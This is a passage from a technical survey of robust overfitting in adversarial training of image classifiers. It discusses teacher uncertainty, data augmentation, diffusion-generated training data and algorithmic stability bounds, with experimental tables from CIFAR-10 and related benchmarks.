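Lee and Chung take the smaller sets for wide networks as a sign of greater capacity, but this may be only part of the reason. If wide networks had only learned more images, the number that all 60 classified correctly should also have grown, but it fell from 21,899 for ResNet-18 to 16,397 for WRN-34-10. The wide networks seem to disagree more with one another, which makes it less likely that all of them will misclassify the same image.

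Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and ran PGD training on a ResNet-18. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images seriously harmed performance. The network therefore learned almost nothing robust from the correct labels of the unlearnable images, consistent with Lee and colleagues' similar test on the 5,000 hardest images.

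That test shows that the images do little good, but not that they cause the decline. To check whether they do, Lee and Chung built training sets from learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell further as they replaced more images, both in PGD training and with a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and the student never fully fitted its training images.

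They also followed individual test images through the decline. In PGD-trained ResNet-18s, 10.2% of the test images were classified correctly under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint but incorrectly at the last, while 3.3% changed the other way, for a net drop of about 7 points. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified over 95% of the newly misclassified images correctly.

These comparisons do not settle whether the teacher must be uncertain about these images in particular, because a teacher with an entropy of 1.9 on them may give soft predictions on all images. Distilling from a confident teacher whose predictions are softened only on the unlearnable set would separate the two explanations.

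### Why a confident teacher does harm

Lee and Chung's two-class model, in which confident targets make a network memorize noise, also explains the difference between teachers. Let z be the student's output for an example, positive when the answer is correct, and let q be the probability the teacher gives the correct class. The student's own probability for that class is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and the slope of the distillation loss with respect to z is:

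σ(z) − q

If the student can't detect the feature that identifies an example, z starts near 0 and σ(z) near 0.5. With a confident teacher or one-hot labels, q is at or near 1 and the slope is about −0.5, so training keeps pushing z upward. The student can raise z only by memorizing the random noise in that example. With a teacher that gives both classes 50%, the slope is zero, so training doesn't push the student to memorize the noise.

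The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- Each example consists of several patches. One contains a robust feature, either learnable or unlearnable, and the others contain only Gaussian noise.
- The student is a two-layer network whose weights cannot respond to the unlearnable feature at all.
- Only a few examples have the unlearnable feature, and each patch has many more dimensions than there are training examples (roughly the square of their number).
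- The attack budget is larger than the standard deviation of the noise but too small to erase the feature.
- The confident teacher is almost certain on every example, while the uncertain one gives exactly 50% on the unlearnable ones.
- During training, the attack can alter only the patch that contains the feature. At test time, it can alter every patch.

Under these conditions, the student always learns the learnable feature. If there are no unlearnable examples, or if the teacher is uncertain about them, robust error on new learnable examples approaches zero. With one-hot labels or a confident teacher, a few unlearnable examples are enough to keep robust error near 50% or higher, because the attacker can use the memorized noise to outweigh the feature. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher holds only for a limited training time, but that is long enough for memorization to occur in the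 other cases.

The restriction on the training attack is the assumption I would question most. Lee and Chung argue that it strengthens their result, because the student fails even in an idealized setting. But it also means the student never trains against changes to the noise it memorizes. An unrestricted attack could cancel much of that noise and might make it harder to memorize.

Their simulation suggests that some of the other conditions are not essential. It used 200 examples, a less confident teacher, and 100 dimensions per patch, far fewer than the theorem requires. Robust test accuracy still collapsed with one-hot labels and with the confident teacher, but stayed high with the uncertain one.

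## More training data and data augmentation

Soft labels reduce the benefit of memorizing a hard image. Extra training data makes memorization more difficult because the network sees each image less often, and augmentation does so by changing the image each time. On CIFAR-10, data augmentation alone can cut a ResNet-18's drop in accuracy under AutoAttack from 5.7 points to 0.8, and half a million generated images remove the drop in a Wide ResNet. The generated images may only delay the drop, but if so, they delay it far beyond the usual length of training.

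### Three sources of extra data

Data augmentation transforms the existing images, for example by cropping or rotating them, and usually keeps their labels. The network rarely trains on the same pixels twice, so it can't lower its loss by memorizing the noise in one fixed image. But every version of an image shows the same object, and if the original is ambiguous or mislabeled, the transformed versions are too.

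Pseudo-labeling adds real photographs with labels predicted by another network. These photographs show new objects and backgrounds, so a pattern found in only one training image is less useful for fitting the rest. The method needs a supply of suitable photographs, and some of the predicted labels will be wrong.

Generated images come from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture through a series of denoising steps. It can produce an unlimited number of images, already labeled if it generates them by class. If the diffusion model is trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, it is trained on the same photographs as the classifier, so any benefit must come from how its images fill the gaps between those photographs.

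### Why augmentation needed weight averaging

In Rice and colleagues' trials, cutout and mixup slowed the decline in robust accuracy but never beat early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues revised that finding in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs and chose checkpoints by PGD-40 accuracy on validation images. They tested at a perturbation size of 8/255 with AutoAttack's two gradient attacks and the MultiTargeted attack.

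The most successful augmentation was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another and mixes their labels. It helped only when combined with weight averaging. Without averaging, CutMix reached about 52.5% robust accuracy, compared with 53.66% for the usual padding and random cropping. With averaging, CutMix reached 57.50%, padding and cropping 54.44%, and Mixup about 55.4%.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating the averaged network as an ensemble, which works best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level after the learning-rate cut. Three checkpoints taken after it had similar accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each misclassified about 888 that the other two got right. With padding and cropping, later checkpoints were worse than earlier ones, so including more of them eventually hurt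 the average. The best decay rate with padding and cropping was 0.9925, which gives the average a memory of little more than one epoch, whereas a longer memory always helped with CutMix.

One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Without augmentation, where overfitting should be worst, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, a larger gain than with CutMix. Perhaps the best checkpoint in that run came so early that averaging mostly removed noise from a high learning rate. Only part of averaging's benefit therefore seems to depend on preventing overfitting first.

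The gain from CutMix held across network sizes, at 1.8 points for a ResNet-18 and 2.9 for a WRN-70-16, which reached 60.07%. On SVHN the gain was only 0.5 points, probably because the photographs often contain several digits and a pasted patch can cover the labeled one.

### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, asked what makes an augmentation useful without averaging. They separated two properties, hardness and diversity. To measure hardness, they took a network adversarially trained without augmentation and compared its accuracy under PGD-50 on the original test images and on augmented ones:

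hardness = robust accuracy on original images / robust accuracy on augmented images

The network had 46.93% robust accuracy on the original images. Rotating the images by 3 degrees lowered this to about 45% (hardness 1.04), and rotating them by 31 degrees lowered it to about 15% (hardness 3.1).

To vary hardness alone, they trained each network with a single transformation at a fixed strength, so that cutout, for example, always removed the same region. As hardness increased, the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one generally shrank. Final robust accuracy rose at first while clean accuracy fell, and beyond some point both fell. A small network reached that point at a lower hardness. A smaller drop is therefore not enough to recommend an augmentation, since a network that can barely fit its training images has little robustness to lose.

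They then held average hardness constant and varied diversity in three ways:

- *Type.* Each image received one transformation from a pool of up to ten. Larger pools gave a smaller drop and higher clean and robust accuracy.
- *Position.* Letting cutout remove a random region instead of a fixed one had the same benefits at almost every level of hardness.
- *Strength.* Varying the strength from image to image clearly reduced the drop for cutout, cropping and rotation, but not for most other transformations.

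Diversity thus has no obvious downside, whereas hardness has to suit the network. The evidence comes from a narrow network under PGD-50, and the hardness measure sometimes fails to predict whether an augmentation helps. For example, removing nearly all color made images easier to attack, but training on them was no better than training without augmentation.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) supports the point about diversity on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Of the transformations tested individually, only changing the contrast improved robust accuracy under PGD-20. Three others clearly reduced it, but including those three in a random mixture still helped.

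Li and Spratling's method, IDBH, applies four steps at random: a horizontal flip, a crop that moves the remaining region to a random place, a change of color or shape, and the erasure of a random rectangle. They searched 80 combinations of settings for the most robust one. The table compares IDBH with other augmentations for PGD training of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracies are in percent, averaged over three runs.

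| Augmentation | Clean, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Averaged weights, best | Averaged weights, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip and crop | 83.99 | 48.21 | 42.46 | 49.18 | 42.93 |
| Cutout | 84.14 | 49.18 | 47.75 | 50.18 | 48.76 |
| CutMix | 81.51 | 49.73 | 48.09 | 50.57 | 47.50 |
| AutoAugment | 84.04 | 49.15 | 48.71 | 49.53 | 49.59 |
| IDBH | 84.92 | 50.74 | 49.99 | 51.49 | 50.77 |

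The final IDBH network is 1.8 points more robust than an early-stopped network trained with ordinary flips and crops, so augmentation alone can beat early stopping. Cutout also does better here than in the first trials, partly because Li and Spratling tuned the size of the erased square to the network. Robustness still falls by three points with CutMix and averaged weights, so it doesn't stay level in every setup as it did for Rebuffi and colleagues.

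The measured benefit of AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of transformations, depends on the attack used for evaluation. An earlier study reported a large gain under PGD, but under AutoAttack the final network trained with it was only 0.5 points better than early stopping. In a narrow Wide ResNet, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack, although it again improved accuracy under PGD.

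IDBH combines well with adversarial weight perturbation. With both, the PreActResNet-18 reached 52.27% at its best checkpoint and 52.21% at the end. On SVHN, IDBH alone raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.86% to 54.09%, only 0.5 points below the best checkpoint. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reported almost the same CIFAR-10 figures for IDBH, with accuracy falling from 50.66% to 50.00%. Because the right hardness depends on the network, *AROID* (2023) trains a second network to choose augmentations for each image as training proceeds.

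### Augmentation as a route to flat minima

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) propose that augmentation works by moving the weights into flat regions of the loss. They reason that a small change to the input can have the same effect as a small change to the weights. If a network multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 1, raising either the input to 2.2 or the weight to 1.1 gives 2.2. A network whose loss is low for every input near a training image should therefore also have a low loss for nearby weights.

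The theorem assumes that an augmentation can produce every image within some small distance of the original, but common augmentations don't. For example, rotating an image through all angles traces a single curve through a space of 3,072 dimensions and misses nearly all the nearby images. Yoo and Yoon checked how often augmented images fall close to the original, but not whether they cover all directions. The theorem also compares the sharpest possible solutions with and without augmentation, which may not be the ones that training finds.

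Their experiments give some support to the link with flatness. In ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10, augmentations that often or sometimes produce images close to the original led to flatter regions by all three of their measures. StyleAug, which changes an image's style and never produces one close to the original, led to sharper regions by two of them.

The link with adversarial robustness is much weaker. Under an ℓ∞ PGD attack, the CIFAR-10 network had 1.5% accuracy without these augmentations, and each of the five lowered it to about 0.5% or less. Some helped under an ℓ2 attack. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, raised accuracy from 22.3% to 29.3%. PixMix raised it to 34.8%, even though it produced nearby images far less often than AugMix.

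None of these networks was adversarially trained, so their results can't show what reduces robust overfitting. PGD training already searches for harmful changes in all directions around each image, and networks overfit anyway. The augmentations that helped most in Rebuffi and colleagues' tests changed images drastically. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which can cover 39% of a CIFAR-10 image. CutMix also changes labels, which the theory doesn't cover. Flatness may accompany successful augmentation, but having fewer chances to memorize the training images explains these results more directly.

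### How the drop changes with the number of images

The early evidence on pseudo-labeled images was noisy because robust accuracy in Rice and colleagues' run fluctuated a lot between epochs. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 pseudo-labeled photographs to CIFAR-10, the decline in robust accuracy under PGD-40 disappeared, even without weight averaging. Adding weight averaging raised robust accuracy further.

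In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) varied the number of generated images. Their diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained WRN-28-10s for 400 epochs with TRADES, weight averaging and slight label smoothing. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, 30% original and 70% generated, so a larger generated set did not lengthen training. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its second column, calculated from these proportions, gives the average number of times training used each generated image.

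| Generated images | Uses of each | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.11 |
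| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

Doubling the dataset with 50,000 generated images removed only a quarter of the drop, while 500,000 removed all of it. Adding more than that made little difference in a run of this length. Wang, Pang and colleagues attribute this to the network being too small to use so much data.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), by Rebuffi and colleagues, had already prevented the decline in robust accuracy with a million images from an older diffusion model. The newer model's images look more like real ones, which raises peak robust accuracy. When Wang, Pang and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps from 20 to 5, the images became much cruder, and accuracy under AutoAttack after training with a million of them fell from about 63% to 58%.

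A smaller dataset can also prevent robust overfitting if its images are good enough. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) reports almost no decline when training used only the higher-quality half of the data. Generated images might therefore help because they are easy rather than numerous. For their one-million-image set, Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the fifth of five million images that an ordinary classifier scored highest, which favors clear examples. But networks trained on their larger, unselected sets didn't decline either, so selecting easy images is evidently unnecessary, though easy images may contribute to the effect.

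If generated images and augmentation both work by preventing memorization, combining them should improve robustness little more than using either alone. With a million generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.35% with ordinary flips and crops, 63.24% with IDBH and 62.81% with CutMix.

### Whether the decline disappears or is only postponed

The timing of the peak in robust accuracy suggests that adding generated images postpones robust overfitting. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked after the network had seen each image 91 times. With 50,000 generated images, it peaked after about 120 passes over the data, and with 100,000, after about 96. Robust overfitting in this setup may therefore begin after roughly 100 passes, regardless of the number of images. However, the falling learning rate complicates the comparison, and three runs are too few to establish a rule.

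Longer training didn't bring back robust overfitting. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10s with 20 million generated images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 63.84% at 400 epochs to 67.30% at 2,400. The best and final checkpoints never differed by more than 0.3 points. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 86 in the 400-epoch run and epoch 88 in the 800-epoch run.

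But even 2,400 epochs used each generated image only about five times. If robust accuracy starts to decline only after 100 passes over the images, the decline would begin after about 50,000 epochs. The experiment therefore rules out a decline within any practical length of training, but robust accuracy might still decline in a network large enough, and trained long enough, to memorize 20 million images. The original photographs are stronger evidence, because each appeared about 480 times in that run, more than twice as often as in Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch experiment, and robust accuracy still didn't fall. Either the network no longer memorized them, or memorizing them did little harm when they made up only a fifth of each batch.

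Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network only on generated images and used each image once. The network was more robust than the previous record holder, which was trained on both real and generated images. A network trained this way has no fixed training set to overfit, though it can still learn the generator's mistakes.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call training on images generated by a diffusion model arguably the most effective approach to robust overfitting so far. They also add a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features toward the diffusion model's. This raised a WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71% without generated images, but a WRN-28-10's only from 67.31% to 67.86% with 20 million. The smaller gain would make sense if the loss term works partly by reducing overfitting,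 which the generated images already reduce, although the networks also differ.

With 50 million generated images and the extra loss, Huang and colleagues' vision transformer reached 72.03% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, four million generated images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.40% to 54.34% for a convolutional network and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a transformer. The benefit therefore extends to larger images and other architectures. However, Huang and colleagues report one accuracy per method and don't compare the best and final checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the late-training decline in robust accuracy also disappears in these settings.

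### Computation, network size and the generator

Generated data adds nothing to the time per epoch, but using it fully takes many more epochs. Training a WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs takes nearly six days on four A100 GPUs at the speed Wang, Pang and colleagues report, compared with half a day for 200 epochs. Generating 20 million images takes almost two more days on the same hardware. Other methods mix equal numbers of original and extra images by doubling the batch, which doubles the computation per update.

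The highest accuracies also need larger networks. With 50 million generated images, a WRN-28-10 reached 67.17% under AutoAttack and a WRN-70-16 reached 70.69%. The larger network has 267 million weights, compared with 36 million for the smaller one, and training it for 2,000 epochs takes about two weeks on eight A100s.

Capacity becomes the bottleneck only once data is plentiful, so ordinary networks aren't necessarily too small for the original data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained networks for 3,000 epochs without augmentation, using designs that limit how fast the output can change. One network fit the CIFAR-10 training images with almost perfect certified robustness (a mathematical guarantee against every permitted change) but did much worse on test images.

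Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to 238 training runs to predict robustness from network size, the number of images and their quality. They found that Wang, Pang and colleagues had used too large a network for their computing budget, and matched that network's robustness with 20% less computation. But their formulas predict that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness on CIFAR-10.

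Augmentation requires far fewer resources than adding training data. Li and Spratling's best WRN-34-10, which combined IDBH with adversarial weight perturbation and weight averaging, had 58.16% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 59.53% they list for a method with 500,000 pseudo-labeled photographs. Finding good augmentation settings takes extra work, however, since each new network or dataset may need different ones.

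Some of the largest gains from generated data depend on a generator trained on photographs outside the classifier's training set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WRN-28-10 had 21.56% accuracy under AutoAttack without generated data. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised this to 23.40%. Using a generator trained on the full ImageNet, from which Tiny-ImageNet comes, raised it to 31.30%. The proportion of generated images in each batch also differed, but most of the extra gain probably came from the generator's additional real training photographs. Results like this belong with those for extra real data, even though the classifier never trains on those photographs.

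## Algorithmic stability and the length of training

Algorithmic stability measures how much replacing one training example changes the trained network. This effect shrinks as the training set grows. Adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training, and the known bounds on its gap between training and test loss grow with the perturbation budget and the number of updates. This growth resembles robust overfitting, but the bounds grow fastest at a high learning rate, when robust test accuracy usually holds steady.

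### Replacing one training example

Let S be a training set of n examples, and let S′ be the same set with one example swapped for another. A(S) is the network that a training algorithm A produces from S, and h(A(S); z) is its loss on an example z, under attack if the training is adversarial. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if, for every such pair of training sets and every z:

E[h(A(S); z) − h(A(S′); z)] ≤ s

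The average is over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order of the images.

Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that s also limits the average gap between training and test loss. Take an example z from S, draw a new example z′ from the same source, and let S′ be S with z′ in place of z. The test loss is the average loss of A(S) on z′, which it has not seen. The training loss is the average loss of A(S) on z, which it has seen. Since z and z′ come from the same source, exchanging their names changes no average, so the training loss is also the average loss of A(S′) on z′. Both losses now concern the same example, and their difference is:

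E[h(A(S); z′) − h(A(S′); z′)] ≤ s

To find s for gradient descent, we compare two training runs, one on S and one on S′, that make the same random choices. If moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss by at most G · d, we only need to bound the distance between the two runs' weights.

In ordinary training, almost every update uses an example that both runs share. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, and the learning rate is not too high, an update on a shared example never moves the runs' weights further apart. With the loss ½θ² and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 move to 0.009 and −0.009. Only the replaced example can move the weights further apart, and it comes up once in n updates on average. After T updates at learning rate η, the gap in loss is at most 2G²ηT/n, which is small when n is large.

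### Why attacks put kinks in the loss

This argument fails if the loss has a kink, a point where its slope jumps. For example, the loss |θ| has a slope of 1 above zero and −1 below it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single update on a shared example moves weights of 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.09 and 0.09, making the distance between them nine times as large.

An attack creates such kinks even when the clean loss is smooth. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, give the exact worst-case change for a linear classifier with weights w, label y = ±1 and an ℓ2 budget of ε. It moves the input a distance ε against the correct class, along the direction of w. The logistic loss under attack is then:

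ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖))

The graph of ε‖w‖ is a cone with its tip at w = 0. Its gradient has length ε and points along w, so it reverses when w changes sign. Near the tip, the gradients of the whole loss at w and −w differ by about ε, no matter how close w and −w are.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the term becomes ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which has a kink wherever any single weight is zero. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, work out the case of linear regression, where the squared loss under an ℓ∞ attack is:

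(|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖₁)²

This loss also has a kink where the prediction fits the label exactly. Xing and colleagues conclude that training against ℓ∞ attacks is generally less stable than training against ℓ2 attacks.

In a deep network, a kink occurs where the worst permitted change switches from one direction to another. Two networks with almost equal weights can then train on quite different versions of the same image. Xing and colleagues add that the attack becomes unstable on images the network has already fitted, because the loss there is nearly flat and no direction is clearly the worst. This could matter late in training, although the gradient with respect to the weights is also small on these images, so a change in the attack's direction may not move the weights much.

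### A first bound for adversarial training

Xing and colleagues applied existing results on losses with kinks to adversarial training. For a convex loss and a constant learning rate η, the distance between the two runs' weights is at most of the order:

η√T + ηT/n

The first term, √T, comes from the kinks and does not shrink as the training set grows. The second, T/n, is the one from ordinary training. If we ignore constants and train on 50,000 images for 200 epochs, with one image per update, the first term is about 3,160 and the second is 200.

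They also constructed a smooth clean loss and two training sets for which the weights drift apart at this rate once T reaches n. Kinks can therefore make training this unstable in the worst case, although typical training may be more stable.

Very slow training would keep both the instability and the remaining training error small. With n training images, it would take n² updates at a learning rate of 1/n^1.5. For 50,000 images, that is 50,000 epochs at a rate of about 0.00000009. Xing and colleagues call this impractical and instead add random noise to the weights and inputs before each attack, so that training rarely lands on a kink in the loss.

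In a simulated linear regression with ten inputs, noise lowered the average ratio of gradient change to weight change between updates only from 179 to 168, but it lowered the 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234. This is expected if noise mainly helps training avoid kinks. Noise also reportedly narrowed the gap between training and test performance in deep networks on CIFAR-10, though a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean higher robust test accuracy.

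Their upper bound does not depend on the perturbation budget, so it is the same at 16/255 as at a tiny budget, where adversarial training is almost ordinary training.

### The bound that grows with the budget

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, brought the budget into the bound by limiting the size of the kinks. Let M be the fastest rate at which the gradient with respect to the weights can change as the input changes. For two weight vectors, the worst-case versions of an image both lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. The gradients of the robust loss h therefore satisfy:

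‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + κ, where κ = 2Mε

Xiao and colleagues call this approximate smoothness. The first term on the right goes to zero as the two weight vectors approach each other, as it would for a smooth loss with constant β. The second term, κ, is the largest jump a kink can cause. In the linear classifier above, M is about ½ near w = 0, so κ is about ε, which matches the jump at the tip of the cone.

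The rest of the proof analyzes one update in each of the two runs. Suppose the robust loss is convex in the weights and no learning rate exceeds 1/β.

- With probability 1 − 1/n, the update uses a shared example, and the distance between the runs grows by at most ηκ.
- With probability 1/n, it uses the replaced example. Each run moves by at most ηG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG.

If dₜ is the distance after t updates and ηₜ the learning rate at that update, then on average:

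dₜ₊₁ ≤ dₜ + ηₜ · (κ + 2G/n)

Both runs start from the same weights, so d₀ = 0. Adding up all T updates and multiplying by G gives the bound on the gap between training and test loss:

gap ≤ G · (2Mε + 2G/n) · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

When ε = 0, this is the bound for ordinary training. Otherwise, the extra term can be far larger than the ordinary one. For example, if G and M are both 1, ε is 0.01 and there are 50,000 images, the extra term in the first bracket is 0.02 and the ordinary term is 0.00004.

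The gap is only part of the test loss. The other part is the training loss that remains, which falls as training continues. Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on this part, D²/(ηT) + G²η, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The sum of the two bounds first falls and then rises, with its lowest point at:

T* = D / (η · √(2GMε + 2G²/n))

In the example, the lowest point comes about 22 times sooner with the attack than without it. Xiao and colleagues propose that this explains robust overfitting and why early stopping helps. Since nobody knows D or the other constants for a real network, they suggest using a validation set to decide when to stop.

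Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap, because the average moves half as far as the last weights. The usual exponential average covers only the last epoch or two. With a cyclic schedule, the bound depends on the average learning rate, so any advantage comes from needing fewer updates.

The lower bound comes from a worst-case construction in which two training sets differ by one example. In the first set, every example has zero gradient at the starting weights, so the weights never change. In the second, the one different example pushes many weights slightly past a kink in the loss. Each later update moves a different weight, and after T updates the two runs are about ηκ√T apart. The true worst case therefore lies between growth with √T and growth with T. The construction needs at least as many weights as updates, and its loss is an artificial function with kinks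 rather than one produced by attacking a classifier.

### Experiments on the budget and training length

Xiao and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using PGD adversarial training with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy declined during training, and faster at larger budgets. The decline was roughly proportional to the number of updates at small budgets and closer to proportional to the square root of that number at large ones. Their theory does not explain this difference.

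Hosseini and colleagues extended the analysis to decentralized training, in which several agents train on their own data and repeatedly average their weights with those of their neighbors. For K agents with N examples each, they obtained the same bound with n = KN. They tested the bound using logistic regression with ten agents, ten examples per agent and 200 inputs. The robust generalization gap, measured in loss, grew with the budget and the number of updates, consistent with the bound. The gap was also smaller when every agent communicated with every other than when the agents worked alone. The bound is the same in both cases, so it can't account for that difference.

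The logistic regression experiment meets the theory's assumptions much better than a deep network does. But with 200 input features and only 100 examples in total, a classifier can fit its training set closely, so a growing generalization gap is unsurprising. The experiment also doesn't test whether robust test accuracy declines, only whether the gap grows.

### Smoother losses and smoother attacks

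If kinks cause the instability, smoothing the loss should reduce it. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that Entropy-SGD, the optimizer that seeks flat regions, can make the robust loss smoother. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, Entropy-SGD greatly reduced the best-to-final drop but lowered the peak.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, set out to design training algorithms that are uniformly stable, because adversarial training with ordinary gradient descent is not. One general way to smooth a loss h is the Moreau envelope:

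minimum over v of:  h(v) + ‖v − θ‖² / (2λ)

For h(θ) = |θ| and λ = 0.1, the envelope replaces the kink with the parabola 5θ² between −0.1 and 0.1 and leaves the minimum at θ = 0. Smoothing of this kind can therefore make the path of training more stable, but if the network that best fits the training set is overfitted, training long enough could still lead to it.

Another option is to update the attack and the weights at the same time instead of completing the attack before each weight update. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) gives bounds indicating that this method may have a smaller gap between training and test performance.

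Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, trace the instability to the attack. They point out that the bound of Xiao and colleagues can't distinguish between attacks, because its constant κ = 2Mε is the same for every way of changing the input within the budget, including a weak attack. They instead measure an attack's expansiveness, which is the distance its altered image moves when the weights change, divided by the size of the weight change. To keep this ratio finite, they consider only weight changes above some minimum size.

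PGD does badly by this measure because it uses only the sign of the gradient. If a small weight change turns a pixel's gradient from 0.001 to −0.001, the next PGD step moves that pixel 2 levels down instead of 2 levels up. Tian and Mao replaced the sign with a smooth function, tanh(γ · gradient), which approaches the sign function as γ grows. They then trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at 8/255. With γ = 100,000, the usual robust overfitting occurred. With γ = 10, test accuracy under the same smoothed attack did not decline.

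However, smoothing the attack also weakens it. If a pixel's gradient stays at 0.01, ten steps of ordinary PGD move the pixel 8 levels, to the edge of the budget, but ten steps with γ = 10 move it only about 2. The network may therefore have avoided robust overfitting for the same reason as networks trained at small budgets. Networks trained with such smoothed attacks were also vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on their training images, so they had not learned the robustness that usually declines in robust overfitting.

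Overfitting doesn't require the sign function either. Tian and Mao tested a family of attacks, including one that divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign. Training against that attack also led to overfitting. They prove that nearly all attacks in this family can change sharply when the gradient changes slightly. The generalization gap tended to be larger for attacks nearer the sign-based end of the family, but those attacks also tended to be stronger.

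Earlier bounds derived by Xing and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues improve as the attack comes closer to the true worst case, but in Tian and Mao's experiments, the strongest attack led to one of the largest gaps. The two results don't contradict each other mathematically, because each is only an upper bound, but they have opposite implications for how accurate the training attack should be.

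Theoretical work often leaves the sign function out of PGD and uses the raw gradient instead. Tian and Mao cite Fu and Wang's 2023 analysis of robust overfitting in very wide networks as an example. When Tian and Mao trained a network of ordinary width with raw-gradient PGD, the gap stayed small throughout training, but the network remained highly vulnerable to ordinary PGD. Theories about the raw-gradient attack may therefore not apply to the training that produces robust overfitting in practice.

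### What a growing bound can explain

An upper bound that rises with training does not prove that the test loss rises. A loss that falls steadily as 1/t always lies below the curve 1/t + t, even though that curve turns upward after t = 1. Likewise, the test loss need not be lowest at T*, where the combined bound is lowest. Tian and Mao acknowledge, as a limitation of their own work, that upper bounds may be inadequate for explaining poor generalization. The bounds also concern loss, which can rise without a fall in robust accuracy.

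For deep networks, the bounds are too loose to constrain the result. With the example constants above and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on the gap passes 2.3 after about 1,150 updates, or three epochs of the usual CIFAR-10 training. Guessing among ten classes gives the same loss of 2.3. The main bound of Tian and Mao shrinks in proportion to 1/n for attacks with limited expansiveness, but it contains a sum whose terms at least double with every update. After 40 updates the sum exceeds two trillion, and the training set would have to double with each further update to keep the bound from growing.

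The assumptions are also far from practice. The robust loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. Xiao and colleagues have a version for non-convex losses, but it requires the learning rate to fall in proportion to 1/t. A rate that started at 0.1 would be about 0.0000026 after 100 epochs, when the usual schedule is still at 0.1. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* drops assumptions about the data but covers only two-layer networks.

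Two experimental results count against Xiao and colleagues' extra term as the main explanation for robust overfitting. The term does not shrink as the training set grows, yet adding 500,000 generated images eliminated the drop in robust accuracy in a Wide ResNet. The term also keeps growing with the budget, but the drop shrinks once the budget exceeds about 10/255, the largest that Xiao and colleagues tested.

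The timing is even harder to explain. The bound depends on the sum of the learning rates, so cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the bound grow ten times more slowly. The table shows how much of the bound's growth occurs in each part of the standard 200-epoch schedule.

| Epochs | Learning rate | Share of the bound's growth | Typical robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.1 | 94.8% | Rises, then stays roughly level |
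| 101–150 | 0.01 | 4.7% | Jumps to its peak, then falls |
| 151–200 | 0.001 | 0.5% | Keeps falling |

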